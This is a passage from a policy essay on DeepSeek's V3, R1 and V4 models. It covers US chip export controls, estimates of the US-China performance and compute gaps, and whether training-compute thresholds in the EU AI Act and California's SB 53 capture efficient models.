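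A cluster of a few thousand chips is also compatible with Amodei's position, since he accepted that China would get tens of thousands and his prediction was about millions. But he also took the mixture of chips DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025 as a sign that the controls were "actually working and adapting", because otherwise DeepSeek would have had only the best chips. By that standard, the findings about V4 count against the controls, because DeepSeek seems to have moved from a reduced version of Nvidia's best chip in 2024 to a full version by 2026, after the rules had become stricter.

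None of this refutes assumption 2, because the controls did not fully deny DeepSeek the chips. DeepSeek had to delay a model, ration access to V4-Pro and perhaps train abroad or buy from smugglers, all of which slowed it down or cost it money. The size of the effect is still unknown. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to foreign data centers entirely.

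### US chip rules after January 2025

The defenders of the controls wanted the government to close the remaining gaps, starting with the H20, while Brookings wanted a narrower policy. Over the next two years, the government took steps toward both.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August it agreed to grant licenses in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Framework, just before companies would have had to comply. Lin and Heim had welcomed the framework because it addressed both smuggling and Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. Its withdrawal left those overseas data centers largely unaddressed.

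President Trump then considered allowing sales of a reduced version of the Blackwell but decided against it. In December 2025 he announced that Chinese companies could buy the H200, the best chip of the Hopper generation and more powerful than the H800s DeepSeek had used for V3. The Commerce Department approved these sales in January 2026, on condition that the chips did not go to anyone who assists the Chinese military. The U.S. government takes 25 percent of the revenue. Few of the chips seem to have reached China at first. Shipments had stalled by late February, and in November China Money Network reported that the American conditions were still complicating approvals and that Beijing was reluctant to let companies buy the chips.

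A new rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Brookings had pointed out the remote-access gap in January 2025, as had Heim and Huang.

DeepSeek's influence on these decisions is hard to establish. The Diffusion Framework came out a week before R1, so R1's success cannot have caused it. Nvidia told investors that when the government restricted the H20, its stated concern was the chip's possible use in a Chinese supercomputer.

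The official document that connects DeepSeek most directly to the chip rules comes from Congress. In the announcement of his January letter, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), Moolenaar cites Nvidia's help to DeepSeek as a reason to enforce the H200 conditions strictly, even if that stopped the sales altogether. He was more concerned that China's military had begun to use DeepSeek's models than that the company had trained them cheaply. According to Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026), a Department of Homeland Security order issued in October 2026 names DeepSeek and keeps the company and its models out of federal civilian procurement. The order does not regulate chips.

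## How far DeepSeek's later models trailed the US frontier

In January 2025 Dario Amodei made two predictions that DeepSeek's later models help test. In the first, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he wrote that it was "temporarily the case that several companies can produce good reasoning models" and that this would soon end as everyone moved up the scaling curve. Several companies could do so at the time because the new method took little money. Turning V3-Base into R1 took only about $294,000 of chip time, which any company with a good base model could afford. Companies with few chips would fall behind once the leaders spent far more on this kind of training. If Amodei was right, DeepSeek should have come closest to the frontier with R1 and fallen further behind afterwards.

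His second prediction concerned AI smarter than almost all humans, which he expected in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the millions of chips needed to build it, he thought, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. On that view, the compute gap should be very large by now and the performance gap should be growing. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from that spring, agreed about compute but predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year.

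### DeepSeek's models after R1

DeepSeek spent 2025 improving its existing models, updating V3 in March and R1 in May, then releasing V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. V4 followed in April 2026, 15 months after R1. SemiAnalysis and the Financial Times' sources attribute part of the delay to DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei's chips.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes two models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, compared with 671 billion and 37 billion for V3. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Much of the new engineering reduces the computation and memory needed for long texts. Some layers merge the stored keys and values of several tokens into one entry, and each new token attends to only some of these entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry, and each new token attends to all the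 entries. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's operations per token and 10 percent of its memory for keys and values. These reductions help DeepSeek, which has too few chips to serve its users.

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 33 trillion tokens. The rule used earlier for V3 gives its pre-training compute:

6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is three times V3's compute but less than half the usual estimate for GPT-4, from 2023. V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same rule, less than V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's base model on most benchmarks.

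The figure for V4-Pro relies on DeepSeek's token count and leaves out post-training, which was more elaborate than R1's. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as math or programming, and then trained a single model to imitate them. Even so, DeepSeek probably fell further behind in compute. The largest models' training compute rose about 8.5-fold in the 16 months between V3 and V4, assuming the fivefold yearly growth used earlier.

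In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters. Early outside tests suggested good value for money more than a clear lead in ability, according to Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 40 points on its Intelligence Index, ahead of the much larger V4-Pro. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) took this as evidence against the "compute-scaling logic" behind AI investment. But a model's size alone does not determine its training compute, because a developer can train a small model on more text or on the outputs of a larger one. An upgrade on October 17 brought V4.1-Flash closer to the frontier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*.

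### Outside tests of V4

DeepSeek concedes in its V4 report that V4-Pro falls slightly short of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning tests, and estimates that its models trail the frontier by about three to six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, ran its own tests of V4-Pro and estimated a lag of about eight months (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026).

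CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and controlled the tools and the number of tokens that models could use. It then analyzed the results as if the models were students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of which models solved which tasks. On its scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of success. V4-Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

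CAISI's estimate is longer than DeepSeek's mainly because it used different tests. These are six of the nine (percent of tasks solved):

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (contest math) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
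| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4-Pro is within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on the first three tests, which are well known. It is 33 to 39 points behind on the other three, which do not appear in DeepSeek's report. PortBench and this set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are not public, so developers have little chance to train for them. Scores on the older tests are also close to the maximum, which leaves the best models little room to pull ahead. Training for public tests and this lack of room would both make DeepSeek's estimate of its lag too short.

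CAISI's estimate depends on its choice of subjects. It gives equal weight to five fields, and V4-Pro was weak in two of them, hacking and abstract puzzles. A mix with more math would have produced a shorter lag. CAISI also belongs to the government that restricts China's access to chips. But it published its method, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4-Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests where it compared costs.

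### Whether the gap has grown since R1

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, much like the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average as of late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, Epoch AI also finds. At that rate, a gap in points converts to months as follows:

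| DeepSeek model | Score | Best released US model | Score | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (January 2025) | 139.3 | o1 | 142.7 | 3.3 | 3 |
| R1 update (May 2025) | 141.8 | o3 | 146.8 | 5.0 | 4 |
| V3.2 (December 2025) | 144.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 9.4 | 8 |

(V3.1 is not in the table because it scored lower than the May update of R1.)

DeepSeek thus fell further behind during 2025, as Amodei had predicted, and no Chinese company caught up that year, contrary to RAND's forecast. The lags in months are approximate, since V3.2's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 147. Starting the comparison at R1 also makes the later decline look larger. Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, and CAISI found V4 to be about as far behind. Measured from V3, DeepSeek's position hardly changed in 16 months, and R1 looks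 like a brief exception. That still fits Amodei's first prediction, because he thought reasoning models had given trailing companies a temporary chance to catch up.

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, but NIST noted that more and more Chinese developers were reaching the level of the country's best. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which were mostly Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, in the first months of 2026. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points would equal nearly seven months. The two figures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps. A much better American model widens the gap in points as soon as it comes out, but the lag in months grows only as time passes without an open-weight model matching it.

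In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), published the day after the model was announced, reported that it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, overtook both DeepSeek's upgraded V4.1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). In early December K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points below the top closed models, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). DeepSeek's upgraded model was therefore even further behind.

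The smallest estimate of the gap comes from LiveBench, another set of tests. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after V4.1-Flash came out, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). V4.1-Flash scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. A percentage gap like this tends to shrink as scores approach 100, whether or not the weaker model is catching up in any useful sense. DeepSeek's model still fell short of 100 by 14 percent more than Anthropic's did, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

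Harder, more specialized tests again showed a much larger gap. Kimi K3 had just come third in the world on a general index when, in July, CAISI and its British counterpart tested its hacking skills (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one of their tests, a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

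Amodei was wrong if he meant that fewer companies would be able to make good reasoning models, because many more could by 2026. If he meant that followers like DeepSeek would fall far behind the newest American models, he was right about 2025 and less clearly right about 2026. Most credible estimates of the lag fall between four and nine months. The writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in November 2026, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

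### Models that companies have not released

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released, the real gap is larger than the measured one.

This probably happened with R1. People compared it with o1, which is 3.3 points ahead of it on Epoch AI's index. But OpenAI had already announced o3 on December 20, 2024, a month before R1 came out, though it did not release o3 until April 2025. The released version scored 7.4 points more than R1, so comparing R1 with o3 instead would more than double the gap. This may overstate the difference somewhat, because OpenAI could have improved o3 between announcing and releasing it.

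Chinese companies may hold models back too. The measured gap understates the real one most when a leading company keeps its best model for internal research or a few customers. The company can then use that model to develop the next one before any outsider has measured it. CAISI's eight-month figure is explicitly based on publicly released models, so it does not cover this case.

### The compute gap

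The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in performance. Wang puts US computing capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates the power capacity and chip count of one of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on and around the buildings, then worked out how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a total capacity of 286 megawatts, and three of them appeared to be running. Cottier and Bye inferred that these three held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend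 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, based on Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time and an assumed four months between sale and use.

A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the operating chips are equivalent to roughly 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed this capacity. The largest AI data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, or over 1.1 million H100 equivalents. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

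Huawei is unlikely to close this gap soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply chip performance by the number of chips and find that Huawei is set to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

However, Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, and these chips do not show up in satellite images of China. In 2026 they were renting the equivalent of about a million H100s and could have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. A million H100s is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger and more than the capacity of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026, which Epoch AI estimates was equivalent to about 690,000 H100s.

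Amodei's second prediction therefore has a mixed record so far. As he expected, American companies have far larger clusters than any known Chinese site. But Chinese companies together already have access to more than a million H100 equivalents, so his condition that China cannot get millions of chips may not hold unless the new rule on remote access stops them from renting chips. The compute gap has also not yet produced a large gap between released models. It is too early to judge the prediction, because it covers the period to the end of 2027 and people disagree about how close current AI is to what he described.

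The compute gap may matter more later. Parrack argues that as AI systems take over research, more compute will mean more AI researchers and more experiments running at once, as well as more AI workers in the economy and the military. A lead of a few months could then grow quickly. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies compete with each other. If a nine-to-one national advantage were split evenly among four American companies, each would have only 2.25 times as much compute as a single Chinese project.

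### Whether the small gap counts against assumption 1

Assumption 1 holds that frontier capability needs frontier-scale compute. If China has only a seventh or a ninth of the compute and trails by only a few months, the assumption may seem to be in trouble. But a few months is a lot of compute when the frontier moves this fast. At the rates used earlier, the leaders advance as if their training compute were growing 15-fold a year. A developer with equally good methods and r times less compute should then trail by:

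lag in months = 12 × ln r / ln 15

The calculated lag is 8.6 months for r = 7 and 9.7 months for r = 9. The measured lag is similar or somewhat shorter, so for China as a whole it is only weak evidence against the assumption. The calculation is rough because it treats each country's total compute as if it belonged to a single company and assumes that both countries put the same share into their best models.

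DeepSeek did better than the usual rate of progress would suggest. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 6.8 times V4-Pro's pre-training compute. Over the eight months between the two models, threefold yearly progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of 2, and tenfold progress by a factor of 4.6. The V4-Pro figure excludes post-training, so the comparison probably overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

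Some American models are stronger evidence that compute alone does not determine performance. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 100 times as much as V3. Grok 3 scored 138.7 on the index, and the March 2025 update of V3 scored 136.5. A company can evidently use a great deal of compute and gain little, but this does not show that one can reach the frontier with little compute. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were all at or near the frontier when released, and Epoch AI estimates that each took at least twice as much compute as V4-Pro, although V4-Pro had the benefit of newer methods.

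Anthropic, which supports the controls, says Chinese companies have stayed close to the US frontier through talent, loopholes in the chip rules and the distillation of American models. If DeepSeek's engineers get more out of each chip, compute matters less than assumption 1 suggests. If DeepSeek had more or better chips than the rules intended, its success is partly a result of compute. If it relied on American models, it still needed somebody else to pay to develop frontier models first.

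Each explanation has some evidence behind it. DeepSeek developed many of V4's methods, but it also borrowed from published work, including Muon, a faster way of adjusting a model's parameters during training. The traces in V4's weights suggest that DeepSeek had access to restricted Blackwell chips. According to the V4 report, DeepSeek also dropped V3's limit on how many servers each token could be sent to. This is a small further clue, because dropping the limit would be easier with fast connections between chips, although DeepSeek also redesigned how it divides the work among them. Nobody has shown how much distillation contributed to V4.

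To refute Assumption 1 by the test set out at the start, DeepSeek would have had to match the leaders' newest models for several generations with a small fraction of their compute. It once matched o1 on many reasoning benchmarks but has trailed the leaders since. Assumption 1 therefore still holds for companies that want to be first, but a company willing to be about eight months behind can use several times less compute.

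The next two years should be a better test. According to Michael Parekh's *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), the US government and American AI companies moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time in November 2026. Parekh suggests that the American lead will grow to nine months, from three to six. If these moves close all three channels but the lag stays the same, DeepSeek's talent and methods will be the more likely explanation for its success, and the case for assumption 1 will be weaker.

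## What the models showed about compute thresholds

DeepSeek's models also test assumption 3, that training compute can identify which models need oversight. V3 and R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models, but their training used only about a third of the compute at which the EU's strictest duties for AI models begin. V4-Pro's pre-training used slightly less compute than that threshold.

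### The three thresholds

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | tell the government about training plans, report on the security of the model's weights, share safety-test results | revoked January 20, 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | in force, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
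| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | publish a report on each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents | in force since January 2026 |

The American order mainly gave the government information. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, points out that the order also set a separate speed threshold for computing clusters, which applied whether their owners used them to train models or to run them. President Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, but the timing was a coincidence, since he had promised to revoke it during his campaign.

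The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities, but its provider can try to prove otherwise. The duties began in August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Amendments in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not these rules, according to the National Law Review.

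SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold. Developers above the threshold that earn more than $500 million a year must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law directs a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

### Where DeepSeek's models fall

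The figures for the American models in this table are outside estimates:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 200% | 20% |
| V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3% |
| R1, including V3 | at most 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 3,500% | 350% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 660% | 66% |
| V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% | 2.5% |
| V4-Pro, pre-training only | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% | 10% |

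The figure for R1 assumes that its 147,000 chip hours were as productive as V3's. They were probably much less productive, so R1 added very little.

All of DeepSeek's models were trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold also doesn't consistently track capability among American models. Grok 3 is well above it but scored slightly lower than R1 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 was at or near the frontier when it came out, though it is probably below the threshold.

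V3 is clearly below the EU threshold too. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to train it on 45 trillion tokens, three times the number it reported. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow compute for some dense models to be estimated by multiplying six by the total number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Applying this formula to V3 would wrongly give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold, because V3 uses only one-eighteenth of its parameters for each token. The provider of a mixture-of-experts model such as V3 has to count the operations the model actually performs. Operations with 8-bit numbers count the same as any others, so DeepSeek's use of them did not lower V3's total under the EU rules.

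V4-Pro is much harder to place because its estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is only 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3 percent, short of the threshold. The simple rule behind that estimate leaves out part of the attention calculation, which added about 13 percent for V3. The correction may be smaller for V4-Pro, whose attention is more efficient, but 3 percent would be enough to reach the threshold. Training after pre-training also counts. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of, excluding a small robotics model, was 14 percent. Adding 1 percent would leave V4-Pro just below the threshold, while adding 14 percent would bring it to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

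V4-Pro therefore probably crossed the threshold, but outsiders can't be sure. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent of the true figure, so DeepSeek could honestly report a total on either side of the threshold. In a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, summarized in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

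Below the threshold, a provider that publishes its model under a free license and meets the Commission's conditions on payment is exempt from some general duties, such as writing technical documentation and appointing a representative in the EU. Above the threshold, the provider loses this exemption and takes on the systemic-risk duties. A fine of 3 percent of DeepSeek's annual revenue, at its September 2026 rate, would be about $30 million. The Commission could also restrict access to V4-Pro in Europe, but this would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

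### How the EU counts later training

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model. V3 and R1 are therefore one model in EU law, and DeepSeek would add R1's reinforcement learning compute to V3's total. The updates DeepSeek released during 2025 appear to belong to this model too. All this later training would have needed about twice V3's original compute to bring the total to 10²⁵ FLOP.

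The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of private training data, even data the developer later throws away. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The total excludes failed experiments, research that only informs the developer's staff, safety tests, and the training of separate scoring models. It also excludes the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the developer uses for distillation. On a plain reading, the training of the specialist models that V4-Pro learned to imitate would not count either.

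These exclusions make the total easier to calculate, but the total then omits some of what makes a model capable. If DeepSeek learned from American models, its total would not include the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic used to train them.

When another company modifies a model, the European Commission generally treats that company as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It expects few modifications to reach the limit for now.

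R1 shows how much a model can improve below this limit. Turning V3-Base into R1 took at most about 5 percent of V3's compute, yet R1 matched o1 in math. If another company had done the same work on V3-Base, the one-third rule would not have made that company responsible for the resulting model. The small models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers are a more extreme case. Training the largest, which has 70 billion parameters, takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for one pass through the 800,000 examples. That is far below even 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

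The one-third rule is only indicative, however. The deciding factor is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could depart from the rule in a case like R1.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the quality and size of the training data and the number of users. The provider takes on extra duties when it learns of the decision and can ask for a reassessment after six months.

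R1 came out before these rules applied, but it would have been a good candidate. The law defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". R1 matched o1 on many reasoning tests and quickly gained a huge number of users. But DeepSeek would have had no duty to notify anyone, because only compute triggers that duty unless the Commission adopts further tests. The Commission would have had to notice R1 itself. That would have been easy in January 2025 because R1 caused a stock market fall, but a model that attracts less attention might be harder to notice.

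If V4-Pro crossed the threshold, DeepSeek could argue that the presumption is wrong because the model is not among the most advanced. CAISI's finding that V4-Pro was eight months behind the frontier would support this. The European Commission says it will consider benchmark results and how far a model exceeds the threshold, which would help DeepSeek's case because V4-Pro would exceed it only slightly. DeepSeek would have to prove its case, and could not do so by pointing to its safety measures. Still, the EU's definition fits R1 better than V4-Pro, even though R1 used a third of the threshold compute and V4-Pro used about the threshold amount.

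### Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Half a year before DeepSeek's releases, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and warned that compute thresholds might soon be obsolete.

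Algorithmic progress makes the problem easy to calculate. If the compute needed for a given capability falls r-fold each year, a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP will take the following amount after t years:

C = 10²⁵ / rᵗ

If algorithmic progress divides the compute needed to reach a given capability by r each year, a capability that initially takes 10²⁵ FLOP will take 10²⁴ FLOP after ln 10 / ln r years. That is 2.1 years at the usual estimate of threefold progress a year, one year at Epoch AI's newer guess of tenfold, and almost five years at the 1.6-fold rate in Patel and Han's experiments.

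The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from 2023. After three years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, a developer that stays just under it can build a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2023 methods. That is more than 10 times GPT-4's estimated compute and above the American threshold. Large training runs have also become affordable to more companies. At V3's cost per operation, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $17 million in chip time.

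People who agree that the threshold is outdated may want to move it in opposite directions. The EU would have had to lower it to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP over those three years to keep covering the same capability, assuming threefold annual progress. It would have had to raise it to 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP to keep pace with the largest models, whose training compute grows about fivefold a year. The two results differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The right choice depends on whether the danger lies in a fixed level of capability or always in the newest models, a distinction Sastry and colleagues drew in early 2024.

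In Brussels, the main complaint has been that the threshold is too low. The drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, according to a document on artificialintelligenceact.eu. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would follow the law's definition, which refers to the most advanced models of the day. It would also leave models like V3 and R1 even further below the threshold.

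### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker that this criticism misunderstands what thresholds are for. They defend the threshold only as a first filter, to make sure that governments know about the models most likely to be dangerous and that developers spend enough on understanding the risks. They argue that a law can require precautions above a threshold, but that developers should be able to drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

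On this account, nobody should be surprised or alarmed when models below the threshold gain an old capability, because regulators will already have examined the first models that had it and will know whether it is dangerous. Heim and Koessler also value training compute because it is hard to cheat. A developer that uses less compute to avoid the rules normally gets a weaker model. Better methods weaken the link between compute and capability, but Heim and Koessler expected that to happen gradually.

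V3 fits this defense fairly well. It was about as good as GPT-4o and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been on the market for at least half a year. A regulator that had studied those models would have learned little from V3 about what AI could do, except that such a model no longer took much compute to train and that anyone could now download one.

R1 is a harder case because step-by-step reasoning was a new capability. OpenAI first showed o1, the first model of this kind, in September 2024, four months before R1. OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates that the leading American models of the time exceeded the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If o1 did too, a filter at that level would have caught o1 but missed R1. Regulators would have had four months to study reasoning models before one became freely available.

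Four months is not much time to test a model, agree on what the results mean and prepare any defenses. It was enough here because R1 was not very dangerous. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, wrote in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (2025) that neither o1 nor R1 was capable enough for truly dangerous uses, such as large autonomous cyberattacks. He added that this might change as models improved, and that people can remove the safeguards from models whose weights are public. If a later model had such abilities and a rival with public weights matched it four months later, the filter would give little protection even if it worked as intended.

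A regulator could have caught V3 and R1 by setting the threshold at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but this would have added every model between that level and 10²⁵ FLOP to a group already larger than the drafters had planned for. It would also have worked for only 16 months. V4-Flash, whose base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have fallen below the threshold. Training compute may still be useful as a filter, but a regulator who wants to catch efficient followers has to lower the threshold often and accept a growing list of models.

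### What reasoning models change

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that thresholds set before reasoning models appeared "were caught flat-footed" and would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier. This is true of R1 under all three laws. It is less clear for o1, which was probably above the EU's threshold but may well have been below the American one.

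Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning uses little compute, and that developers fine-tune the same model too often for repeated measurement to be practical. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If R1's reinforcement learning was worth that much, a model at a third of the EU threshold performed like one at 1.7 to 6.6 times the threshold. They had left this training out partly because it uses so little compute, but after R1 that looks more like the problem, since a model can become much more capable with little additional compute.

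The EU counts training done after pre-training, but for R1 this would have raised the total by at most 5 percent, however much the model improved. The EU's method may become more useful as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek would have needed at least 37 times as much reinforcement learning as it reported for R1 to bring V3 to 10²⁵ FLOP. A leading company could afford that, and a rule that counted only pre-training would not count any of it.

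None of the training thresholds covers compute that people spend on using a model. Taking the most common of many answers, for example, raised R1-Zero's score on a math contest by about nine points with no further training. Writing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 10,000-token answer from R1 takes:

2 × 37 × 10⁹ × 10,000 = 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

A user could generate a thousand such answers to one question with less than a millionth of V3's training compute. Two people with the same downloaded model can therefore get quite different results, depending on how many chips they have. A safety test that uses little compute may also underestimate what a user with many chips could do. The revoked executive order's threshold for computing clusters could have covered some of this use, because it applied regardless of a cluster's purpose.

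### Moving or replacing the threshold

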